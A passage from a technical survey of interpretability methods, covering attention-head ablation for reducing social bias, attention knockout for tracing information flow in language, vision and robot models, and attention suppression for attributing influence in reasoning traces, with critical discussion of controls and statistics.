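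Their method, DiffHeads, collects fair and unfair answers from both kinds of prompt. It scores each head by how closely its output aligns with the first few tokens of the answer, then zeroes heads that rank highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones. As a control, they zeroed random heads. These are the percentages of unfair direct answers, where "two turns" means that the question was split across two messages:

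| Model and dialogue | Original | Random heads zeroed | Selected heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

Zeroing random heads made the answers less fair in three of the four rows, so the improvement depends on which heads are zeroed.

The role of the selected heads is less clear. DiffHeads picks heads that promote the opening words of an answer, which are often the name of a group. Zeroing these heads might make the model less likely to name any group, without changing which one it picks more often when it does choose. That may be a good outcome for a chatbot, but it would lower the unfairness score even if the stereotype were just as strong. Another language model judged the answers and was told to count a refusal to choose as fair,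 and a model that picked men and women equally often would count as highly unfair. A lower score is therefore weak evidence that the stereotype itself has weakened. How often the model chose each group would be better evidence.

Han and colleagues attribute the difference between the prompts to biased heads that are active in direct answers and largely dormant in step-by-step ones. In their preliminary test on Qwen, however, zeroing last-layer heads tagged as unfair changed the unfairness score by up to 18 for direct answers and up to 60 for step-by-step ones. Removing a dormant head should have little effect, so this result fits their explanation poorly unless the two tests involved different heads.

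They also describe the models' loss of ability as minimal. On a test of general knowledge, Llama fell from 58.8% to 52.1%, and on school mathematics from 86.3% to 82.1%. The standard deviations are about 0.3 points, so these drops are too large to be noise. Qwen lost about two points on each test.

### Removing part of a head

Zeroing an attention head that responds to gender also removes any other functions the head has. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) uses a method called ROBIN to try to remove only the part related to gender.

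Jahan starts with 1,584 pairs of sentences that differ only in their pronouns and ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss is to their attention weights. For each of the top 20 heads, ROBIN records how the head's output changes between the two versions of up to 400 pairs, and finds the four directions that account for most of that change. If V is a matrix with these directions as its rows and x is the head's output, ROBIN replaces x with

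x − VᵀVx.

This removes the part of x that lies along the four directions and keeps the rest. The bias measure, called the gap, is the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the two pronouns, in percentage points. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The zeroing columns use the simpler of Jahan's two rankings for choosing heads to zero:

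| Model | Gap, original | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

ROBIN preserves language modelling much better than zeroing heads does. The different rankings yielded mostly the same heads, so this advantage probably comes from how ROBIN modifies them. Zeroing reduces the gap more in the two smaller models, but it badly degrades their language modelling.

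General damage to a model can easily shrink the gap without changing how strongly the model favours one pronoun relative to the other. If a model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 20%, halving both reduces the gap from 40 points to 20, but "she" is still three times as likely. This could explain part of the result for zeroing in DistilBERT, where perplexity nearly doubled. It explains the ROBIN result in BERT poorly, because perplexity fell slightly there. ROBIN might still have damaged BERT's handling of pronouns in particular, including in sentences such as "The woman said that she", where the model should distinguish between them. Such damage would barely change perplexity on general text.

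Jahan used the same sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and acknowledges that this favours the method. The only separate bias test is StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50% as neutral. Under ROBIN, all four models moved 0.7 to 1.5 points further from 50%. StereoSet also covers race, religion and professions, which ROBIN did not target, so this is not strong evidence of harm, but there is no sign that the improvement carries over to other sentences.

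### Scoring heads with and without the background

Image models can be biased by backgrounds, for example by recognising a seabird from the water behind it. Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, a 2026 study, connect heads to this input feature by removing both. They first find the part of each image that the model needs for its prediction and treat the rest as background. They then replace the background with the image's average colour and measure the change in the prediction, D, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Next, they zero one head and repeat the measurement to get D₋ₕ. The head's score is the average over images of

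D − D₋ₕ.

A positive score means that the background matters less once the head is removed. The score measures the head's role in using a particular part of the input, which ordinary head ablation does not.

D₋ₕ could also shrink because the model became less certain about everything, but measuring accuracy helps to rule this out. Maliha and Hougen zeroed the 16 highest-scoring heads in InternVL2-26B and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds on land or water. Average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.8%, and worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities rose from 62.4% to 84.7%. General damage to the model would not produce gains like these, so this is the best evidence among the studies here that removing heads can have a specific effect.

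Half of the zeroed heads were in the middle layers, twice as many as in the early or late layers. Removing only these middle-layer heads reduced reliance on the background most, but the effect per head was about the same in the middle and late layers.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) looks for gender and age bias in an image model's predictions of 42 professions. After attention heads were removed, predictions shifted toward the correct occupation, which again suggests that the removal did more than damage the model. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

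### Signed and unsigned scores

The sign of Maliha and Hougen's score distinguishes heads that increase reliance on the background from heads that reduce it. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) show a problem that can arise when a score has no sign. They remove neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between attention layers, but the problem is the same for heads.

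One method runs models on pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim". A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. A neuron that pushes the model toward a stereotype can therefore score as highly as one that pushes against it.

Suppose four neurons contribute +6, −5, +2 and −1 to a model's bias, which is their sum, +2. Removing them in order of absolute size gives:

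| Neurons removed | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | +2 |
| +6 | −4 |
| +6 and −5 | +1 |
| +6, −5 and +2 | −1 |

The bias changes sign at every step, and the first removal doubles its size. Removing only the third neuron would have brought it to zero.

Martra and colleagues found a similar pattern on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. On questions about religion that don't give enough information to answer, Llama-3.2-1B had a bias score of 5.33%, where positive scores mean the answers favour the stereotype. Zeroing five neurons lowered the score to 3.67%, and zeroing 40 raised it to 6.67%. In the 3B model, zeroing five neurons raised the score from 6.00% to 6.67%, while zeroing 20 lowered it to 1.50%. On questions that contain the answer, zeroing the same 20 neurons changed the score from +3.84% to −1.67%.

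The results for generated text were just as mixed. With five neurons chosen for race set to zero, the 1B model no longer wrote that a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man. But it wrote that neighbours began to hate a Latino family, which it had not written with those neurons intact.

The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The scores are consistent with a set of 600 ambiguous religion questions, so the largest fall, 4.5 points, could come from as few as 14 changed answers. Zeroing random neurons might also change a few answers in either direction, but Martra and colleagues did not test this. The 1B model kept an average of 99.5% of its performance on general benchmarks, but they did not run those benchmarks on the 3B model with 20 religion neurons removed, where the bias changed most.

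Jahan's ranking and the gap it aims to reduce are also both unsigned, the ranking because it uses the size of a gradient. A signed score would be better, but a head's sign may still depend on the rest of the model. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) classify heads as facilitating a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it, and find that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads. A researcher who removes some heads should therefore score the remaining ones again.

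### Specific effects and general damage

A bias score can fall because a model has lost a stereotype, or because it has become worse at using the words in the question. The studies differ in how well they can separate these:

| Study | Comparison | Check on abilities | Other bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Untrained model | Not needed, since they remove nothing | Second set of pronoun sentences |
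| Zayed and colleagues | Random changes to the model's parameters | AUC, perplexity, seven benchmarks | Race, religion and other groups |
| Han and colleagues | Random heads | Code, mathematics, knowledge | Several kinds of group within one question set |
| Jahan | Zeroing whole heads | Perplexity | StereoSet |
| Maliha and Hougen | Other pruning and training methods | Accuracy | Two datasets with misleading cues |
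| Martra and colleagues | Unmodified model only | Five benchmarks | Spanish version of BBQ |

Zayed and colleagues also used random changes as a control. In text generation, these changes made the output more toxic for every group and raised perplexity substantially, while adjusting β reduced toxicity and left perplexity about the same.

Removing random heads is a weaker control when the selected heads are more important than average. *Pruning the Paradox* reports that in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the heads most consistently associated with a single concept matter more to performance than random heads and also amplify social biases. Removing them could therefore lower a bias score while doing more general damage than the control. Han and colleagues tested general abilities only after removing their selected heads, so we cannot tell whether removing random heads did comparable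 damage. A fairer control would remove other heads whose removal reduces accuracy by the same amount.

Another approach is to test whether the model can still use the same demographic information legitimately. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to professions, where an uneven pattern suggests stereotyping, and to names, where there is a correct answer. They then removed components extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. Removing one set reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2% and accuracy on names by only 2.1%, which suggests that it affected the bias specifically. Removing another set barely reduced the bias but cut accuracy on names by 14.5%, which suggests that it mainly damaged a legitimate ability.

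They also asked the model which level of education each profession requires, and measured how far its answers were from American labour statistics. Removing one set of components increased this distance by 75.5%, because the model then answered "Bachelor's" for almost every profession.

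## Blocking attention between words in language models

Attention knockout blocks attention only from chosen positions to chosen others, which makes it more selective than removing a whole head. It can therefore test whether information from a particular word reaches the answer by a particular route. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study how language models complete factual sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Most later studies follow its procedure.

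### The procedure

The mask that stops words from attending to later ones adds an entry M(r, c) to the score for each attending position r and source position c. The entry is minus infinity if c comes after r and 0 otherwise. A knockout changes a few more entries:

1. Choose an attending position r. This is usually the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from the vector there.
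2. Choose the source positions c, such as those of "Beats" and "Music".
3. Set M(r, c) to minus infinity in every head of a layer.
4. Do the same in a window of neighbouring layers, and let the model compute everything else as usual.
5. Compare the probability of the original answer before the knockout, p, with its probability afterwards, p′, using the relative change (p′ − p)/p.
6. Move the window through the model and repeat.

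Within one layer, a knockout is equivalent to setting the blocked attention weights to zero and renormalising the rest. A 60% relative drop in the probability of the model's original answer can be from 0.50 to 0.20 or from 0.95 to 0.38, and that answer may still be the most probable one afterwards.

### Recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues ran their experiment on two models that are now old, the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They used 1,209 factual queries that GPT-2 completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. The window covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

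In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the last position to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (here, ownership), cut it by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues infer that the last position first collects the relation and then uses it to extract the matching fact from the subject.

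Part of the 60% fall is unrelated to the subject's meaning. In these models, blocking the first position usually lowers the probability substantially whatever word is there, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest fall was 40%. That figure may be too low, because leaving the first position open keeps part of the subject visible whenever the subject comes first. The order of the two effects did not change. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a variant that blocks every position except the first and the current one, to keep the model in a fairly normal state.

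In the query "Beats Music is owned by", a single knockout removes only a small share of the attention weights on the subject. Suppose each word is one token. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so there are 3 × 2 × 25 × 48 = 7,200 weights from "is", "owned" and "by" to the two subject words. A nine-layer knockout from "by" to those two words sets 2 × 25 × 9 = 450 of these weights to zero, so about 94% remain.

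For the same query, Geva and colleagues also found that a feed-forward update to the subject's vector in layer 20 of GPT-2 promotes words such as "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". In their gradient analysis, "owned" is relevant to the prediction only in the first few layers, after which its information seems to have moved to "by". The subject words stay relevant until much deeper in the model. We would therefore expect blocking attention to "owned" in early layers, or to the subject in late ones, to make the prediction worse. Blocking "owned" late should have little effect, because "by" would already contain its information.

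The position of the information within the subject also matters. When GPT-2's last position could attend to only one token of the subject, the prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last. With any other subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. Only the last token can attend to the whole subject, so it collects information from the earlier ones. If we blocked attention only to "Beats", we might find a small effect and conclude that the word hardly matters, although the model could not identify the company from "Music" alone.

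### How information gets around a block

In both of these cases, information has bypassed the knockout. It may reach the last position before the blocked layers and stay there through the residual connection. It may also arrive after the blocked layers, or travel through a third position, for example from "Music" to "owned" in one layer and from "owned" to "by" in a later one. Geva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and block several layers at once to reduce it. A wider window blocks the direct route in more layers, but information can still travel through a third position even if the window covers every layer.

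A model may therefore still use a word even when blocking attention to it has little effect. For example, *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and finds that they can still use the question even when the final position is blocked from attending to it at every text layer. This is because early layers copy the question's content into the punctuation and formatting tokens that follow. The paper concludes that the knockout measures what direct attention adds to this copied information, not the model's total access to the question.

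The indirect route from the image to the last position, through the other text, can matter much more than the direct one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B answered 99.5% of questions about spatial relations in one dataset correctly, compared with 25% without the image. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had no effect, but blocking the other text from attending to it lowered accuracy by 40.5 percentage points. On a simpler task, recognising shapes, neither block had any effect, although accuracy without the image was again about 25%. Most likely, either route is enough for that task, just as either of two sentences about sport was enough for the text classifier in the earlier example.

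### A robot that seems to ignore its instructions

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, applied knockouts to models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one of these models, π0.5, the image and instruction tokens attend to each other before the model generates an action. LIBERO-Goal is a set of ten simulated tasks in the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. LIBERO-10 contains ten longer tasks in mostly different scenes. These are the percentages of successful attempts, out of 200, with attention blocked in all layers:

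| Attention blocked | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| From actions to the instruction | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Between the image and the instruction | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 10.5 | 71.5 |

The rows below the second row suggest that the instruction leaks to π0.5's action tokens through the image tokens, which take it in before the model generates any action. When that route is also blocked, success on LIBERO-Goal falls to about one in ten, which is what a robot would achieve by always doing the same task. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the same combined block leaves a success rate of 71.5% on LIBERO-10. Shi and colleagues conclude that language has a limited role when this model generates actions, and π0.5 appears to ignore its instructions on LIBERO-Goal if the second row is read alone.

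Large effects also need careful interpretation. On LIBERO-10, blocking only the attention between the image and the instruction reduced success to zero, but additionally blocking the actions from attending to the instruction brought it back to 71.5%. The model cannot have failed for lack of information, since it had even less in the second case. Perhaps the instruction tokens, cut off from the image, take on unusual values that disrupt the actions. A large effect shows that the blocked attention matters to the model's behaviour, but that attention may not have carried any information the task requires.

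### Choosing the layers

Blocking direct attention between words in a single layer tests whether the model needs it in that layer when neighbouring layers can still do the same job. Blocking it in a window of adjacent layers tests whether the model needs it at roughly that depth. Blocking it in all layers tests whether the model needs it anywhere, but does not show where.

Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers. Larger windows produced larger falls, and the relation usually still mattered in earlier layers than the subject. The exception was a one-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking the relation made no significant difference, perhaps because its information moves over several layers. Shi and colleagues suggest that if blocking all layers is destructive but every window has a mild effect, the information probably moves over many layers. If one narrow window is destructive,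 those layers may be a bottleneck. In π0.5, blocking the actions from attending to the image at the most vulnerable depth reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%.

A window with a fixed number of layers covers a larger share of a model that has fewer layers. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used a nine-layer window, which covered 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models they tested. Those models seemed to behave differently from the larger ones, but the difference shrank with smaller windows. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also warns that the result of a knockout depends on the window and on the part of the prompt that the researcher selects.

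### Models without attention weights

Endy and colleagues adapted the method to Mamba, a family of language models without softmax attention. A Mamba layer updates a running state as it processes text, but its output at each position can also be written as a weighted sum over earlier positions. The researchers treated the weights in this sum as attention weights and set chosen ones to zero. These weights do not have to add up to 1, so this version does not renormalise them.

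They tested 672 facts that every model in their comparison completed correctly. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, GPT-2 and the newer transformers Llama 3 and Mistral. The relation mattered mainly in early layers in GPT-2 but in later layers in the Mamba models. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended strongly on the first position. Late use of the subject therefore seems fairly general, but the order in which models use the subject and the relation seems to vary.

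In Mamba-1, blocking the last position's link to itself over the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The model already got all 672 facts right, so a block that only raised the probability of the model's top answer would look the same as one that improved its recall. Repeating the test on facts the model gets wrong would distinguish these explanations.

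Like most knockout studies, *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which extends the method to audio, mainly uses examples that the model solves reliably, because a block's effect on an already wrong answer is hard to interpret. This is reasonable when looking for routes that support a correct answer, but it leaves out the routes that cause mistakes. *From Vision to Language* (2026) applies knockouts to video by blocking the prompt text from attending to the video.

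### Adding controls

Control knockouts block something comparable that should not matter, which helps separate a specific effect from general damage. For example, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention between a cultural item and the group associated with it, then repeats the test with a group not associated with the item. It also compares the selected heads with 100 random draws of heads.

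In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction to follow either the image or the text. Blocking the generated words from attending to the specified source made little difference, but blocking the instruction from attending to it had a large effect. To rule out the possibility that the instruction mattered only because it was close to the answer, they also blocked nearby tokens that specified the answer's format, which had minimal effect.

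In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (November 2026) report the most thorough set of controls. They examined Laya, a small model that classifies a text by choosing among several options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing it. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the vector at that marker.

To find out whether their fine-tuned version of Laya relies on the options' names or descriptions, the researchers moved each name onto another option's description. The model then chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description for 66.9% of 320 sampled questions. Blocking each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (of 28, counting from 0) reduced this to 16.2% (95% confidence interval 12.6% to 20.7%).

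The table shows more of their knockouts. The third column covers 160 questions from two subject areas that the researchers did not use to select components. The last column gives accuracy on all 320 questions with the names in their original places.

| Attention from each marker to | Layers blocked | Followed the misplaced name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
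| Its own name | 12–15 | 65.0% | 90.6% |
| Its own name | 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Its own name | 18–21 | 57.5% | 90.3% |
| Its own name | All 28 | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Its own description | 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| The question | 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| The text to classify | All 28 | 71.2% | 90.3% |

This is strong evidence that the names affect the decision through direct attention in the middle layers. The effect is large, depends on which layers are blocked, and holds for questions that were not used to select those layers. Blocking the descriptions has the opposite effect, as we would expect if names and descriptions compete. The control knockouts changed the rate by at most 5.9 points across all the four-layer windows. Very little of the names' influence reaches the decision indirectly here, since blocking direct attention in every layer almost eliminates it.

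In the last row, which Khan and colleagues treat as a control, blocking attention to the text in all 28 layers leaves accuracy at 90.3%. No model could classify a text this well without using it, so the information must reach the scores by another route, perhaps through the words of the options or through two further layers after the main 28, which mix all the positions. This row shows that removing attention does not damage the model in general, but it does not show that the text is irrelevant.

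Knockouts also revealed an influence from the names that was not apparent in the model's ordinary behaviour. Another version, trained on examples with changed and misplaced names, followed the misplaced name for only 11.2% of the 320 questions. When the researchers blocked the markers from attending to the descriptions, that version and a similar one followed the name 56% to 58% of the time. Training had left the route from the names in place and strengthened the competing influence of the descriptions.

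Attention weights were only a rough guide to these effects. Four-layer windows with more attention on the names tended to have larger knockout effects (rank correlation 0.73), but there were only 13 windows, and they overlapped. Across the 448 heads, a head's attention to the names did not correlate with the effect of ablating that head (0.01). Khan and colleagues also recorded their predictions beforehand, and nine of the 12 they could score were wrong, including one that the names would matter in the first third of the model. The study used synthetic questions and one architecture, so the layers that mattered here may differ in other models.

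### Repairing mistakes

Most knockouts damage correct answers, but Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tested whether a knockout could correct wrong ones. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions, each about one image, and added five irrelevant images to each question. They repeated each question with the options in different positions and counted the answer as correct only if the model was right every time.

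The distractors turned 2,323 correct answers into failures, while 4,118 answers remained correct. The researchers then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28:

| Attention blocked | Failures repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From everything else to the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| From all text after the images to the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| From the last position to the distractors | 3% | 2% |
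| From each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |

Huynh and colleagues repaired almost none of the mistakes when they blocked only the last position from attending to the distractors, even in all 28 layers. Most of the harm reaches the answer through other text, such as the question, which attends to the distractors and passes their content on. A researcher who tested only the direct route would have wrongly concluded that the distractors' content had little to do with the mistakes.

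The column for lost answers is needed to compare the two blocks. In one of the five datasets, BLINK, blocking each image from attending to earlier material repaired 53% of failures, more than the 49% repaired by blocking the text from attending to the distractors. But it also lost 46% of the correct answers, while the block on the text lost 5%. Across all five datasets, the block on the text repaired about 1,090 answers and lost about 200, while the block between images repaired about 230 and lost about 2,350.

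Blocking attention in more layers does not always repair more failures. Blocking each image from attending to earlier material repaired 29% of failures when applied only in layers 0 to 8, but 12% when applied in every layer, probably because the later blocks did more harm than good. Blocking the text from attending to the distractors repaired 19% of failures when applied only in the early layers, 47% when applied only in the middle layers, and 7% when applied only in the late layers. Applying it in all layers repaired 57%, less than the sum of 73%. This may be because blocking any one of several groups of layers is enough to repair some failures, or because blocking more layers undoes some repairs.

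Huynh and colleagues bootstrapped their confidence intervals by resampling their questions 10,000 times, with replacement, and recalculating the repair rate each time. For the block on the text in the middle layers, the 95% interval was 45% to 49%, which is narrow enough to rule out chance in the choice of questions as an explanation for the difference between 47% and 3%. The interval does not account for the choice of model or layers, and they ran these knockouts on only one of the three models in their study.

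## Suppressing attention to sentences in prompts and reasoning traces

A knockout blocks attention only between chosen positions, so information often reaches the answer through other positions. To prevent this, attention suppression blocks or reduces attention to a feature from every later position, in every layer and head. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and information moves between tokens only through attention. Completely blocking attention to a sentence therefore keeps its content from reaching any later position. The model then processes later tokens as if the sentence were missing, except that they keep their original position numbers.

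Researchers suppress attention to find out which parts of a prompt, or which steps in a model's written reasoning, affected the text that follows. An early version of the method only reduces attention rather than removing it, and sometimes fails to reduce it.

### Scaling the scores of one token

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, multiply the attention scores of one token by a constant. For token i and every attending position t, in all layers and heads, they replace the score eₜᵢ with

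(1 − f)·eₜᵢ, where f = 0.9.

They then measure the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the target text. The token's importance is the increase in loss when its attention scores are scaled. In their example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. "Burgers" has the highest importance of any token, at 14.2.

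AtMan needs n extra runs for a prompt of n tokens, whereas a gradient method needs only one backward pass. But AtMan uses less memory, because a backward pass has to store the results of the forward pass, which roughly doubles the memory needed. AtMan took one to three seconds of computing time to explain an image of 144 tokens, about ten times as long as the gradient method, but the gradient method could not run on a model with 34 billion parameters within 80 GB. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel, and treating a whole paragraph as one unit reduces their number.

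An object in an image often spans many tokens, so suppressing only one may have little effect because the others carry similar information. AtMan therefore also suppresses tokens whose input embeddings have a cosine similarity s of at least 0.7 to the chosen token's, multiplying their attention scores by 1 − f·s. With f = 0.9, the chosen token's scores shrink to 10% of their original size, and those of a token with similarity 0.7 shrink to 37%. The resulting importance measures the effect of suppressing the whole group, so a patch of background that resembles a panda can get high importance because suppressing it also suppresses the panda.

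Scaling has a more basic problem. Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, which lowers the attention weight only if the score was positive. Suppose a query gives three tokens these scores:

| Scores | Weight on the first token | After multiplying its score by 0.1 | After setting its score to minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 79% | 38% | 0% |
| −1, −3, −3 | 79% | 90% | 0% |

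The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the two rows represent the same behaviour before the intervention. Scaling then reduces attention to the token in one row and increases it in the other. How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model's scores are negative.

Deiseroth and colleagues nevertheless found that scaling worked better than masking tokens completely. On questions about a passage of text, AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7%, compared with 72.7% for the best gradient method. On images, the figures were 65.5% and 60.5%. These benchmarks compare the highlighted words or pixels with the ones people marked as the answer. They therefore test whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful.

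### Suppressing one sentence of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This text, the reasoning trace, becomes part of the model's input, so we can ask which earlier sentences influenced each later one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Anchors* using DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

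Their procedure keeps the text of the trace fixed:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Block all attention to one sentence from later tokens, in all layers and heads, and run the model over the same text again.
3. At each later position, compare the original probabilities p with the new ones q using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.
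4. Take the logarithm of each divergence and average over the tokens of each later sentence.

One run with attention to a sentence suppressed measures that sentence's effect on every later sentence. A trace of 144 sentences therefore takes 144 runs, which give effects for about 10,300 sentence pairs.

*OBC-Prune* (2026), a method for making reasoning models smaller, uses the same intervention to score each sentence by its average effect on all later tokens. It then subtracts a correction, because an early sentence has more later text to influence.

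Bogdan and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20 bits, four for each of the five digits. Sentence 12 introduces a check for leading zeros, and sentence 13 introduces a conversion to decimal, which leads to the correct answer of 19 bits. The model identifies the conflict, repeats its arithmetic, and suggests in sentence 66 that "leading zeros are not counted". Suppression shows strong links from sentence 12 to both the conflicting result in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66, and from sentence 43 to the question about the difference in sentence 65.

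These links make sense as a chain of reasoning, but the last one could also have a simpler cause, since sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros. Blocking attention to sentence 12 would make that phrase harder to predict in sentence 66, even if the model didn't need sentence 12 to work out the explanation. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by expressing the doubt in sentence 12 in different words.

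### Why suppression and resampling differ

Bogdan and colleagues compared suppression with a second method, resampling, which lets the later text change. They had the model continue the trace 100 times with sentence i kept and 100 times from the point just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They counted only replacements with a different meaning. The importance of sentence i to a later sentence j is

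P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i replaced),

where j "appears" if the continuation contains a sentence similar enough to it. In a trace about page numbers, for instance, a sentence proposing to check the hundreds place again raised the chance of a later checking sentence by 0.43.

Resampling measures a total effect. If sentence A leads the model to write B, and B leads it to write C, replacing A can remove both B and C. Suppression measures a direct effect, because B stays in the text after the researcher blocks attention to A. The model can still use B to predict C, even if it would not have written B without A.

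Sentence 13 of the binary example illustrates this. According to resampling, it affected the final answer more than any other sentence in the trace, because without it the model often kept to its wrong approach. But none of the five links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight from the suppression results starts at sentence 13. Once the model has written out the decimal conversion, it no longer needs the sentence that proposed doing so.

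A similar pattern appears in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies suppression to traces of 101 addition problems. The direct effects on the final answer came mostly from steps near the end. An early step can still affect the answer indirectly by changing the steps that follow, but not when the text is fixed.

An auditor therefore needs resampling to find out whether a model would have reached the same conclusion without a particular thought. Suppression tests only whether the model uses that thought when it writes a later sentence, but it takes much less compute. For a trace of 144 sentences, suppression takes 144 runs over existing text, while resampling takes about 14,400 new continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

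### How much the correlation proves

Suppression gives useful results only if the model behaves normally when a sentence is missing, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the model process off-distribution information. A suppressed trace can contain a conclusion without its premises, or a correction without the mistake. Resampling avoids this problem because the model wrote every continuation itself, so Bogdan and colleagues checked whether the suppression results agreed with those from resampling.

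The average rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27), and it was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. The average was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. They suggest that the correlation is higher for nearby sentences because fewer sentences lie between them, so the total effect is closer to the direct one.

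The agreement is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it only weakly supports any particular link. With a correlation of 0.20, the ranks from one method explain about 4% of the variance in the ranks from the other, and with 0.34, about 12%. The methods would disagree somewhat in any case, because resampling gives a negative score when one sentence makes another less likely, whereas a KL divergence measures only the size of a change.

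The distance between sentences could also produce much of the agreement. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from traces and found that a step's importance to later ones falls quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that. If the effects measured by suppression and resampling both fade like this, they will correlate even if neither method can tell which of two equally distant sentences mattered more. The correlation would also be higher among close pairs, where the decline is steepest. Comparing only pairs that are the same distance apart would test this explanation.

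Bogdan and colleagues could also have split the resampled continuations into two halves and correlated the results. A correlation of 0.20 would be impressive if the two halves correlated at only 0.3, but if they correlated at 0.9, noise could explain little of the gap.

Unmodified attention weights did about as well. Bogdan and colleagues identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation with its average effect on later sentences of 0.22 when the effect was measured by resampling, and 0.19 when it was measured by suppression. These correlations are across sentences instead of pairs of sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.20. But they suggest that a correlation of this size is not enough to show that a method has found causes.

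### Predicting the effect of ablations

Suppression requires a separate run for each part of the text, whereas the original run already computes the attention weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked whether these weights could predict the effects of suppression. Their method, AT2, is based on the observation that some heads attend to the relevant words and others don't, so an average over all heads includes weights that are poor evidence of relevance.

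AT2 learns one coefficient θ for each head. The score of a source s, such as a word or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ·Aₗₕ(s),

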